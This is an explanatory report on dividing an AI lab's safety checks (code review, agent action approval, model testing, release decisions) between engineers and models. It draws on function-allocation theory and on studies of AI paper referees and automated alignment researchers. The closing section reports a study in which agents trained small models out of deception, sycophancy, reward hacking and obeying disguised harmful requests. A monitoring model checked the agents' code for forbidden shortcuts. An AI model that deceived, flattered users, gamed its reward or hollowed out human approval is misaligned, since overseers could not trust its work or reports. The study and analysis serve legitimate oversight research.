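# Function allocation between people and AI in the safety review of AI systems

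## The Fitts list and the checks in an AI lab's safety review

Function allocation is deciding which tasks in a system people do, which machines do, and which they do together. It is part of human factors engineering, which fits equipment and procedures to the people who use them. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003) illustrates the idea with airliners, which are designed so that pilots and automation can divide the work differently in different phases of flight. Pilots usually control both course and altitude during takeoff, may hand altitude to the automation in the climb, and often leave both to it in the cruise.

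AI companies now have to decide how to divide their safety checks between people and models. A person used to check new code before it went live, an AI agent's command before it ran, and a model before it went on sale. Increasingly, a model does the whole check, or it does most of the check and a person does the rest. The best-known rule for dividing work like this is to give each task to whichever side does it better. The rule goes back to the Fitts list, which a group of American psychologists drew up in 1951 for air traffic control.

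### The 1951 report

The project began in December 1949 with a discussion between the psychologist Paul Fitts, who chaired a National Research Council committee on aviation psychology, and an official of the Civil Aeronautics Administration. The Air Navigation Development Board funded the group, which was to study the board's long-range plans. Ten psychologists spent the summer of 1950 visiting manufacturers and control facilities, met for ten days in late August to plan and write the report, and then revised the draft three times with help from more than twenty-five outside experts. *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, by Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, was published in 1951. It is 84 pages long, and Fitts was its editor.

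Most of the report is a research plan. The list comes from the third chapter, where the group had to guess what people would be doing in a control system that nobody had built yet. They sketched four possibilities: full automation with no operators; automation with people standing by to take over; a mostly automatic system in which people perform certain critical functions; and control by people who have much better displays and computers than before. They reasoned that knowing in general what people do better than machines, and what machines do better than people, would help them choose.

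On the human side they put six abilities:

- Detecting very faint light or sound. The eye can pick out the flare of a match 15 miles away on a dark night.
- Perceiving patterns. A driver recognises her own car from any angle, in any light, dusty or clean.
- Improvising and using flexible procedures. A machine of the time tried only the kinds of solution its designer had planned for.
- Storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant piece when it matters.
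- Reasoning inductively, which means getting from a mass of observations to a new principle. Nobody had built a machine that could do this.
- Exercising judgment. The group's example was an experienced controller in an emergency unlike any he has seen, who draws on the ones that resemble it.

They credited machines with five:

- Responding quickly to signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely. Disoriented pilots who were suddenly shown their instruments took 1.55 seconds on average just to begin righting the aircraft.
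- Performing repetitive, routine tasks. Machines make fewer errors at these and do not get bored.
- Holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, which people find hard.
- Reasoning deductively, computation included. A machine can work through every consequence of a set of rules, provided somebody has built the rules in.
- Doing many things at once. A person who is thinking hard is "essentially a one-channel computer".

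Both halves of the list compare people with "present-day machines", and the group added that nobody could foresee what machines engineers might build later. They called their comparisons a starting point and admitted that some of their claims were little better than informed opinion. They did not consider cost, except to say that for any fixed budget there is probably one best mix of people and equipment. In the same chapter, they warned that people are poor monitors of automatic machines.

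Later readers turned the list into a rule. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) describes the literal reading, in which designers should automate the functions that machines perform better and assign the others to the human operator. Engineers also call the list MABA–MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at", a label that de Winter and Dodou trace to 1970. The list has had severe critics and a few determined defenders, and almost every study of function allocation still starts by discussing it.

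### Three ways to divide the work

Giving the task to the better performer is one of three policies that Inagaki describes, following a 1991 classification by the systems engineer William Rouse.

Comparison allocation turns the Fitts list into a procedure in which the designer compares person and machine on each task and assigns it to the more capable one. Suppose a lab plants bugs in 200 pieces of code and has both its engineers and a model look for them. If the model finds more of the memory errors and the engineers find more of the design mistakes, the lab has the model check for memory errors and the engineers check for design mistakes.

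In leftover allocation, the designer automates everything that can be automated, and people get what remains. A lab that worked this way would install an automatic check for every kind of flaw that some tool can look for, and would send its engineers only the cases that the tools cannot handle. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, described something close to this as the predominant engineering viewpoint, and added that many control engineers see the human as a mere disturbance that they should design out of the system. Inagaki (稲垣, 2018), in *機能配分* ("Function allocation"), observed that leftover allocation can give the machine all the manageable tasks and people only the troublesome ones.

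Economic allocation assigns each task to a person or a machine according to cost. If a model can read a piece of code for a few cents and an engineer's reading costs fifty dollars, the task goes to the model. But if a lab would need three months to build an automatic test for a product that it will assess only once, a person does the assessment, even though automation is technically possible. The Japanese text uses the example of Charlie Chaplin tightening bolts on the conveyor belt in *Modern Times*, dull work that stays with a person because a machine would cost too much. Inagaki adds that when cost alone divides the work, one person's tasks may have nothing to do with each other, and people may wrongly assume that the machine is handling something.

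All three policies often assign a task the same way. They differ when a model can do a task far more cheaply than a person but somewhat less well. Comparison allocation keeps such a task with the person, while the other two give it to the model.

### The checks, in order

A safety review pipeline is the sequence of checks that code, agent actions, models and products pass through before anyone uses or releases them. Companies name and arrange these checks differently, and in practice they return to earlier checks, but most of the work falls under five headings.

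A code change is an edit to a codebase that an engineer or a model submits for review. Most programmers call it a pull request, and Meta calls it a diff. An agent is a model that uses software tools to take actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages.

| Check | What goes in | What the checker decides | If a bad item passes | If the checker stops a good one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
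| Review of code changes | The edited lines, a description, test results | Merge, send back or reject | A bug or security hole in a running system | An engineer waits, or reworks sound code |
| Approval of agent actions | One proposed command, and the task it belongs to | Allow, refuse or ask the user | Deleted files, leaked passwords, messages nobody can unsend | The agent stalls and the user has to step in |
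| Testing of model behaviour | A trained model and a set of test tasks | Whether the model does, or can do, something unacceptable | Everyone further along relies on a wrong finding | Needless retraining or restrictions |
| Product risk assessment | A plan for a feature: what it does, who will use it, whose data it needs | Launch, change or drop the feature | Harm to users, perhaps millions at once, and legal penalties | A late or weaker product |
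| Release decision | The results of the earlier checks, and the safeguards in place | Release, restrict or hold back | Harm or misuse on the scale of the whole user base | Lost revenue, and benefits that arrive late |

The number of items varies widely between the rows. An agent can propose hundreds of actions in a day and a large company merges thousands of code changes in a week, but even the busiest lab releases only a handful of major models in a year. Mistakes are mostly more serious in the rows with fewer items. Engineers can usually undo a bad code change soon after they notice it, but nobody can take back a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) once they are public. Agent actions are an exception, because they are numerous and nearly all harmless, but a few, such as wiping a database that has no backup, cannot be undone.

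Labs have already split some of this work between people and AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an automated reviewer, a version of the company's model Claude, that reads proposed code changes for bugs and security flaws before they can merge. For model testing, Google (2026) reports using both human expert oversight and automated adversarial testing, in which software attacks a model with inputs designed to make it misbehave. At OpenAI, people still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). Such a decision is normally a sign-off, meaning that a named person makes it and answers for the result.

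### How to tell whether a checker is any good

Comparison allocation depends on knowing who does a check better, and judging that takes more than one number. Recall is the share of real problems that a checker catches, and the share it misses is its miss rate. Precision is the share of its warnings that are right, and the wrong ones are false alarms. Both must be interpreted alongside the base rate, which is the share of items that have real problems.

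If 10 of 1,000 items are harmful, the base rate is 1%. A checker with 90% recall catches 9 of the 10. If it also flags 5% of the 990 harmless items, it raises about 50 false alarms. Whoever reads the roughly 59 warnings will find that only 9 are right, a precision of about 15%.

In general, with base rate *b*, recall *r* and a false-alarm rate *f* among harmless items:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

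The example checker's warnings are mostly wrong because harmless items outnumber harmful ones by 99 to 1, not because the checker is bad. Its precision would rise to 67% if 100 of the 1,000 items were harmful, and fall to about 2% if only one were. Overall accuracy is a misleading measure here, since a checker that passed every item in the original batch would be right 99% of the time without catching any harmful items.

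If a person reviews only the items the machine flags, they read 59 items instead of 1,000. But they miss the one harmful item among the roughly 941 unread items, and they have to spot the 9 real problems among warnings that are mostly false alarms.

There is also a trade-off between recall and false alarms, so the better checker may depend on the job. A more cautious checker than the one above, with 70% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, would catch 7 harmful items and raise about 10 false alarms. The checker above would catch two more harmful items but raise about 40 more false alarms, so it is better only if missing one harmful item is worse than about 20 false alarms. It is clearly the better choice for checking an agent that might wipe a database, while the cautious checker is clearly better for flagging untidy variable names.

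Recall is hard to measure because it requires knowing about the problems that everyone missed. A lab can plant problems or look back at what went wrong. Anthropic looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on its chat service, claude.ai, and found that the automated reviewer would have stopped about one in three of them before release if it had read every code change. This is recall on an unusually hard set, since all of those bugs had got past whatever checks existed when they were written. A lab would also need the false-alarm rate to know how much extra reading the tool makes for engineers. Release decisions are too few for anyone to estimate either rate from them, so these measures help little there.

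### Why the division matters now

Software companies could long rely on people to check code because people also wrote it, and nobody writes code much faster than a colleague can read it. At the leading labs, AI now writes or helps write most new code. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for code that OpenAI's models write or help to write. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that Google's share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75%, and that human developers review the code afterwards.

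The volume has grown too. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, as the company warns, but they are close to the right measure of a reviewer's workload, because the reviewer has to read them. Raw model output has grown even faster. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text with the company's AI tools in June 2026 as in November 2025. Not all of that text needs a reviewer, but a person or a system has to decide which parts do.

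Human reading speed has not changed. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours a day to read eight times as much code. Otherwise, the engineer would have to spend an eighth as long on each line or let something else do the reading.

There is good evidence of the same squeeze outside the labs. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) used records of engineers' work at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI coding tools early with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents raised the number of lines written by 30% and the number of code changes submitted by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that teams completed and put into use, showed no statistically significant rise, and the estimates rule out a gain of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted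 agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of the changes needed revision.

Anthropic expects to meet the same limit, and writes that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude generates it. A company in that position will be tempted to automate the review as well, and the effect on safety would be hard to see in the existing data. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that these data consist mainly of capability benchmarks, which may not show whether people's ability to oversee AI research can keep pace as the research speeds up. They propose measuring oversight directly.

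## The dispute over the Fitts list and the methods offered in its place

Designers have used the Fitts list for decades, though seldom in any organised way. A 1997 review of practice, cited by de Winter and Dodou, found that the list and its variants were still the most common technique for allocating functions. Yet when Price and Pulliam examined the histories of then-recent American military systems for *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems*, they found none whose designers had divided up all the work systematically, even though Defense Department regulations required it. They attributed this to the lack of a recognised method. The list's critics think the problem is more basic, and that it is a mistake to compare people with machines task by task at all.

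### Jordan's paradox

The psychologist Nehemiah Jordan thought the facts in the Fitts list were all correct, but he argued in 1963 that comparing people with machines is a self-defeating way to divide work between them. To make the comparison, a designer has to describe the person's work in terms that also fit a machine, such as speed and error rate. An engineer can then use that description as a specification and build a machine to meet it. Engineers can keep improving the machine but can't do much to improve the person, so the machine eventually outperforms the person. A designer who allocates by comparison will therefore keep taking tasks away from people until none are left.

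Fitts had seen the same problem a year earlier, in 1962. He wrote that anyone who understands how a person performs a function has a mathematical model of that function, and ought to be able to build a device that performs it as well or better. If nobody can build one, he wrote, that "simply indicates our ignorance" of psychology. In the same paper he admitted that he had fallen into the trap of trying to make a list, and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

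De Winter and Dodou think the paradox is fallacious. The 1951 group credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically, such as inductive reasoning, so comparing people with machines did not commit anyone to describing people as machines. That answer was fair in 1951 but is weak now, because machine learning lets engineers build a machine for a task that nobody knows how to describe, provided they have examples and a way to score the results. In the psychologist James Reason's 1987 version of the paradox, a task that someone can describe exactly should go to a machine, and any other task needs the flexibility of a human being. Language models that review code are a counterexample to the second half of this. They find flaws in code even though nobody has written down exactly how an experienced reviewer senses that something is wrong with a change.

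So the paradox now applies to any task that somebody can score, even if nobody can describe it. Suppose a lab has 5,000 code changes, each labelled with the flaws that later turned up in it. The lab can use them both to compare its engineers with a model and to train the next model, which will then do better in the next comparison.

Jordan's argument concerns where comparing people with machines eventually leads, but a lab has to allocate its checks now, with the models it has. That outcome is also not obviously bad. If a model catches more security flaws than an engineer and raises fewer false alarms, and catching flaws is the engineer's only job, then the lab should take the engineer off it. The paradox is an objection only if the description of the job leaves out something the engineer contributed.

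Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) argue in *The ironies of 'human factors'* that people have always compared humans and machines on technological terms, which rarely favour humans. They object that this comparison treats the variability of human work as a defect, when people's readiness to depart from the plan keeps badly designed systems running. An engineer reading a code change for security flaws may also notice that a colleague has misunderstood the product, or ask why anyone wants the feature. A recall score for security flaws measures neither contribution. The lab could score these contributions too, but its criteria would then become a specification for a model that also makes them.

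This argument doesn't apply to everything a reviewer contributes. For instance, improving a model's recall doesn't make it accountable for a sign-off. Hollnagel and Dekker also judge the 1951 report a little too harshly, since its foreword, by the psychologist Morris Viteles, warned against relying only on the "machine" model of human behaviour.

### Why swapping a machine for a person changes the job

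Comparison allocation assumes that a designer can replace a person with a machine in one task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Critics call this the substitution myth. Dekker and Woods (2002) argue in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra* that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. A list of who does what therefore describes the work as it was before automation.

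Hollnagel and Dekker give the example of anaesthetic teams who received new equipment for monitoring patients during heart bypass operations. The teams found that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure only if they rearranged the display first. Before every operation, technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, chose which channels would appear in a window with a fixed scale, and called up that window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen. A designer who had compared people with machines at reading blood pressure would have missed this setup work, because the new equipment created it.

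In code review, an engineer who used to read code may end up judging a model's comments about code. In an invented example, engineers working alone catch 60% of the security flaws that a lab has planted, and a model working alone catches 70%. If the engineers keep reading as carefully as before, and their misses are independent of the model's, then together they miss 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of the flaws and catch 88%. If the engineers stop looking for anything the model has not flagged, the pair catches 70% at best, and less if an engineer dismisses a correct warning. The lab can't work out from the two separate scores which of these results it will get.

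There is some evidence that generative AI changes the work around it. Chen and Stratton found that reviews took longer after firms adopted coding agents, so agents meant to write code also changed the reviewers' work. For *De-skilling, Cognitive Offloading, and Misplaced Responsibilities*, Shukla, Bui and colleagues (2025) collected more than 120 articles by designers of websites and apps, along with 62 Reddit posts and their 1,575 comments. Most of the designers expected AI to take over their repetitive tasks and free them for creative ones, which is the substitution idea. A few had found that checking the output used up the time they saved. Nobody timed the designers' work, so this is evidence about what they believe.

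Dekker and Woods concluded that researchers should stop refining lists and ask instead how to make people and automation "get along together". Lintern (2012), in *Work-focused analysis and design*, grants that the critics of function allocation have a point, but thinks their remedies could "cripple our discipline". In Lintern's view, designers still have to decide who does what, and a human factors specialist who won't discuss it has little to offer the engineers. Lintern is right, because a lab that installs an automated reviewer has to decide whether the reviewer can block a merge, and advice about teamwork is not enough to make that decision.

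The valid part of the substitution objection is that a lab should compare whole arrangements instead of scoring an engineer and a model separately. These include engineers alone, the model alone, engineers who read the model's comments before the code, and engineers who read the code before the comments. This takes more work, but the lab is still comparing options and then allocating the review work.

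### Which entries survive language models

Fitts and his colleagues said that their list would become outdated. De Winter and Dodou noted in 2011 that computers could already beat people at face recognition and lip-reading under some conditions, and that machine learning had enabled computers to reason inductively. Because of language models, much of what the list says humans do better no longer holds, at least for work that consists of reading and writing text.

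Induction is no longer exclusive to humans, since training a model consists of drawing general patterns from many examples. Machines can now improvise too. A coding agent may write a small program to test a hunch, and a different one when the first fails. Long-term memory remains partly a human strength. A model has absorbed far more public code, and more descriptions of known flaws, than any engineer could read. But an engineer may remember that the team already rejected the same design after an argument in a corridor, and if nobody wrote that down, the model can't draw on it.

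Judgment in an emergency unlike any before is the hardest entry to assess. There are by definition few cases to test anyone on, so a lab can't show whether a model is better or worse at it than an experienced person. It stays on the human side of the list for lack of evidence, so people's claim to it is weaker than it was in 1951.

Language models have also made the machine half of the list less accurate. Speed and the ability to do many things at once still hold up well as machine strengths, because a lab can run a thousand copies of a model. Reliable repetition and strict deduction are strengths of ordinary software, but less so of a language model, which may report a flaw on one reading of a code change and overlook it on the next. Jordan described people as flexible but inconsistent and machines as consistent but completely inflexible, a contrast that would group language models with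 people. A lab can therefore assign each check to an engineer, a language model, or a conventional scanner that applies fixed rules the same way every time.

None of this refutes the rule that people later drew from the list, which is to give each task to the better performer. A lab can replace wrong entries and keep following the rule, but the new entries will go out of date too. A January comparison of engineers and one model on a safety check is weak evidence about the model that replaces it in June. A lab that follows the rule therefore has to keep repeating the comparison, and has to keep some engineers doing the check by hand so that it can compare them with each new model.

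### The list as a description of what gets automated

De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a scientific theory that explains which functions designers have automated, rather than as a method for choosing the next one. Read this way, its central claim is that designers automate a function if and only if the machine surpasses the person. De Winter and Dodou judge the theory by standards that psychologists apply to models of the mind, such as plausibility, simplicity, fit with the data and scope, and find that it does well. It is easy to understand and applies to everything from aircraft to robots, while the more elaborate rivals tend to fit one application and many have never been used outside the laboratory. It also matched practice in the cockpits and control rooms of the time, where machines collected data and ran the automatic controls while people diagnosed, planned and decided.

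The Fitts list describes software companies in 2026 less well. Models now diagnose faults and plan changes, and engineers spend more of their time monitoring the results, which the 1951 group warned that people do badly. The list's general claim holds up better than its particular entries, but partly because de Winter and Dodou count cost as a kind of performance, alongside precision, power and speed. A company that replaces a good reviewer with a cheaper and worse one then fits the theory as well as a company that does the opposite. With cost included, comparison allocation is indistinguishable from economic allocation, and it's hard to think of a case of automation that would count against the theory.

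The bigger problem for a lab is that the defence only describes what companies tend to automate, without advising on whether they should.

### Price's plot

Several researchers have tried to supply the advice, and the search continues. *Function Allocation* (2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, set out to find techniques suited to modern technology. It starts from two questions, whether complete automation is mandatory and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, someone has to divide the work. So a lab that could automate a check completely, but doesn't have to, still has a decision to make, whereas under leftover allocation that decision would already be made.

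A single code change can show how three of the better-known methods differ. Suppose a coding agent adds a page to a lab's chat service where users can download their old conversations. The web address of each conversation ends in its number. The agent leaves out the check that the conversation belongs to the person asking, so anyone who changes the number can read a stranger's messages. All the tests pass because nobody wrote one for this. The lab has to decide who reviews such changes for security flaws, and it has the invented scores from above, which are 60% recall for engineers and 70% for the model.

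The earliest of the three methods comes from the nuclear industry. In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) objected to assuming that machines must be good at whatever people do badly. Both people and machines are very good at slowly sorting objects by size, and neither is well suited to weighing several values against one another. Pulliam and colleagues therefore judged people and machines separately on each task. Price's plot shows how well a person would do the task on the horizontal axis, from unsatisfactory to excellent, and how well a machine would do it on the vertical axis.

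Every task is then a point, and its position determines what the designer does next:

- If the machine's performance is unacceptable, the task goes to a person by default.
- If the person's performance is unacceptable, it goes to a machine.
- If both are unacceptable, the designer should redesign the task, or include it only as a last resort. Flying an aeroplane was in this corner in the early days of aviation.
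- If both are acceptable and one is much better, the better one normally gets the task.
- If both are acceptable and about equally good, the designer can decide on other grounds, such as cost, what workers prefer, or which design has already proved itself.

The plot is one step in a longer procedure that Price and Pulliam describe. The designer first identifies the tasks that must go to a machine, for instance because a regulation requires it or because no person could react in time. The designer then identifies the tasks that must go to people. Price and Pulliam's examples include devising strategies, detecting patterns and assigning values to events, though detecting patterns is now a poor example. The designer takes both steps for the whole system and then for its parts, and makes the best choice for each remaining task. Finally, the designer tests whether people can do the jobs they have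 been given and whether anyone would accept such jobs, which earlier procedures did not check. If the allocation fails either test, the designer repeats the procedure.

For the conversation page, the scores of 60% and 70% are close. If the lab finds both acceptable, it can choose by cost and give the check to the model. But if the lab insists on catching at least 80% of such flaws, neither the engineers nor the model is good enough, and the lab should redesign the system. It could make the server refuse every request for a conversation that belongs to someone else, so that a forgotten line in one page can't leak anything. This is a better remedy than any reviewer, and someone working from the Fitts list would have no reason to think of it.

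The answer depends on the minimum, though, and the method does not supply one. Pulliam and colleagues put no numbers on either axis. They thought performance had too many aspects to measure, and reported that almost no figures existed for mental tasks. A lab that plants flaws can now supply some of those figures. A harder problem is that the plot scores person and machine separately, so it cannot show how well they would perform together, even though Price and Pulliam allow for such combinations and say the two should complement each other and not compete. The engineer and the model each fall short of 80% alone, but together they would reach 88% if the engineers kept reading properly.

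### Stages and levels of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide the task itself into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The usual measure is a ten-level scale that Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6 the person has a limited time to veto it. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the person.

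The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage and asks how it would affect people's workload, awareness of the situation, skills, and tendency to trust the machine too much. The designer then considers the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action, adjusts the levels, and repeats the process. The model incorporates much of the substitution objection, since its premise is that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Parasuraman and his co-authors accepted high levels of automation in the first two stages but wanted a lower level for decisions where mistakes have serious consequences and the machine is imperfect.

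A lab that followed them might divide the security review like this:

| Stage | What it involves for the conversation page | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Collecting the edited lines, the code that depends on them, and past flaws in the same files | High: software collects all of it |
| Analysing information | Working out whether a stranger could reach someone else's conversation | High: the model traces the code and reports |
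| Selecting a decision | Merging the change, sending it back or rejecting it | Middle: the model recommends, an engineer approves |
| Carrying it out | Merging the code and putting it into use | High: software does it after approval |

This method leaves the decision with the engineer, although Price's plot gives the whole check to the model on the same scores. The results differ because the plot's axes show how well the engineer and the model each do the check, but not how much harm a leak would cause. A lab using the plot could account for that harm only by raising the minimum score.

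The division into stages may not match how people work. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in complex systems, share the concern that models of this type may not describe how operators of those systems behave, so that their predictions disagree with what researchers observe. A language model also makes it harder to separate analysis from decision, because it chooses which files to open and which findings to report. An engineer who sees only the report can't object to something missing from it. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, make the same point about research, where whoever controls which evidence and alternatives reach the decision-maker can shape the decision without formal power over it. If the model overlooks the missing line in the conversation page, its report will show no problems, and the engineer will very likely approve.

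### Five requirements for a workable allocation

Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett, aerospace engineers at Georgia Tech, gave up looking for the best allocation. In 2014 they reviewed the ways in which allocations had gone wrong, in practice and in the research literature, and derived five requirements that any allocation should meet:

1. Each person or machine can do every task it receives, taken one at a time.
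2. Each can do its whole set of tasks together, including at the busiest moments.
3. The coordination that the division creates stays within reason. Messages, handovers and waiting are work too.
4. The division suits the way the work unfolds. When a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch and the automatic throttle controls its speed, each affects the other, and a change by one can force the other to compensate.
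5. Designers choose the division deliberately and early, before anyone has built the technology around it.

Comparison allocation deals only with the first of these. Feigh and Pritchett also distinguish who carries out a task (authority) from who answers for the outcome (responsibility). Unless a machine has proved safe in all foreseeable conditions, people remain responsible for what it does, even if they cannot tell whether it is right.

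The arrangement in the table above can require more hours than an engineer has. Suppose that each engineer has 40 code changes a day to approve, and that reading one carefully takes 15 minutes. Reading them all would take ten hours. The arrangement meets the first requirement, because the engineer can review any one of the changes, but it fails the second, because nobody can review all 40. The engineer will approve most of them based on the model's report, and will still be answerable if a change exposes users' conversations to strangers. Zheng and colleagues would call this approval ceremonial. In their account, approval has substance only if the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually overrule the recommendation.

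The third and fourth requirements also cause trouble. Every time the coding agent revises a change, the model produces a new report and the engineer has to start again. The number of changes also varies, and there may be 100 on the evening before a launch. A division of work that succeeds on an average day can therefore fail when a mistake would reach the most users.

A lab could meet the requirements by giving the engineers fewer changes to review. If 10 of the 40 changes touch logins, permissions or stored conversations, an engineer could read those properly in two and a half hours. The model could check the other 30, with the power to block a merge until somebody fixes any flaw it finds. The change to the conversation page would be among the 10 that the engineer reads. This differs from the result of the stages model, where an engineer approves everything, and from the result on Price's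 plot, where no engineer sees that change. The lab would also have to sort the changes, and a sorting mistake would send a dangerous change past the engineers without anyone noticing.

Of the three methods, Feigh and Pritchett's is the most useful for ruling out a bad plan but the least useful for finding a good one, because several divisions of work could pass and they don't say how much coordination is reasonable. They also warn that many faults show up only in a detailed simulation or in real operation. For the lab with the conversation page, testing in real operation would mean planting flaws in the live queue for a few weeks, including launch evenings, and counting how many get through.

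## Experiments that compare people and models on the same work

Comparison allocation needs scores for people and models on the same work. Some of the most detailed comparisons cover refereeing scientific papers, training bad behaviour out of small models, and making decisions with a model's advice, all of which are similar to a lab's safety checks.

### Refereeing scientific papers

A referee, like a code reviewer, reads someone else's work and lists what is wrong with it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon et al., 2026) compared human and AI referees on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews were referee reports that the journals had published, up to three per paper. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed the same early manuscripts that the human referees had read. Each model worked as an agent that could open the supplementary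 files, run the authors' code and search the web, except for the publisher's sites. It could make at most five criticisms per paper.

Each report was then split into single criticisms, and 45 scientists from matching subfields spent a total of 469 hours rating 2,960 of them. A scientist first judged whether a criticism was correct. They rated the significance of correct criticisms on a three-step scale, then judged whether the referee had given enough evidence for those that were at least marginally significant. A criticism passed in full if it was correct, highly significant and supported by enough evidence. The scientists also picked the best and the worst human referee of each paper.

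| Referee | Correct | Average significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

GPT-5.2 scored higher than the best human referee on the combined measure, and the other two models did not differ significantly from that referee. All three models were wrong more often than the best human referee, but their correct criticisms tended to be more important.

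The last column measures a kind of precision, which is easier to achieve with a short list. The models were told to raise only major problems, and at most five, while the human reports averaged about nine criticisms. In absolute numbers the order reverses, with 544 full passes for the best human referees and 259 for GPT-5.2. A longer list might not have lowered the models' precision, though. In a later test with an AI judge, Kim and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's limit from five criticisms to fifteen, and its precision stayed at about 95%. Its recall of the good criticisms that human referees had made rose from 27% to 42%, still less than half.

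The scientists also left written comments, 392 of which named a strength or a weakness of the models. Together with the ratings, they support a modern counterpart to the Fitts list, at least for refereeing. Models did better at:

- Reading the authors' code (28 comments). GPT-5.2 used one paper's code to show that the text left a central formula ambiguous.
- Checking statistics (45 comments), for example noticing that a paper treats related samples as independent.
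- Recognising what a technical term or method commits the authors to (27 comments).
- Comparing distant parts of a paper, such as the abstract and the results (15 comments).

People did better at:

- Being right, although this holds only for the best human referee of each paper. The worst was wrong slightly more often than the models.
- Knowing what a field considers normal (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that researchers at CERN customarily keep in-house.
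- Keeping their demands reasonable (46 comments).
- Keeping track of a long document (37 comments). Claude Opus 4.5 complained that an air-quality paper ignored a known bias in climate models, when the paper had a whole procedure for correcting it.
- Finding different problems from one another.

The entry on code at least partly reflects how long the work takes. The scientist who rated GPT-5.2's criticism of the formula was impressed, and explained that checking code takes too long to do regularly. A person with a free week might check it just as well. The entry on what a field considers normal is more useful to a lab, because it suggests that a model may find real departures from good practice and still misjudge how serious they are. An engineer who knows that the team accepts a certain shortcut in test code would have to correct the severity ratings.

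The last entry on the human side may matter most. Kim and colleagues compared each criticism in one report with each criticism in another report on the same paper, and counted how often the two made the same point about the same thing. This happened in about 3% of pairs when both referees were human, 5% when one was a human and the other a model, and 21% when both were models. They then calculated how many criticisms an author would receive from different panels of three referees, counting only those that passed in full and that nobody else on the panel had made. Three people supplied 3.9 of these per paper, as did two people with one model. One person with two models supplied 3.5, and three models supplied 1.8.

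The five-criticism limit explains part of that drop, but the all-model panel also had the lowest share of useful criticisms. An editor who compared referees one at a time would see that each model matched or beat the best human and might give all three places to models. The authors would then get about half as much useful criticism. A lab with several checkers therefore also has to measure how much their findings overlap (correlated errors).

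This study relied on expert opinion, with no known answers to check it against. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they disagreed about its correctness 14% of the time and its significance 40% of the time. The raters also knew which reports came from models, which could have biased them in either direction. All 82 papers were eventually published, so the study can't show whether a model would recognise an unpublishable paper. The papers came out between 2020 and October 2025, so the models may have been trained on some of them or their referees' reports.

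### Training bad behaviour out of models

Anthropic has sponsored a comparison of people and models on safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to fix ten alignment failures, which are ways a model behaves contrary to what its developers want. The failures included deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), making up facts, and obeying disguised harmful requests. The models to be fixed were small, with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

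Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and wrote it up before seeing any score. A monitoring model checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the small model, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks.

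The score for each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the training closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when progress is uneven. For example, closing 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another gives √(0.9 × 0.1), or 30%, rather than 50%.

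The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, which is exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants. Each failure also had a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method improved the model's score on all ten. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns. The trained models behaved better in almost every Petri audit. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

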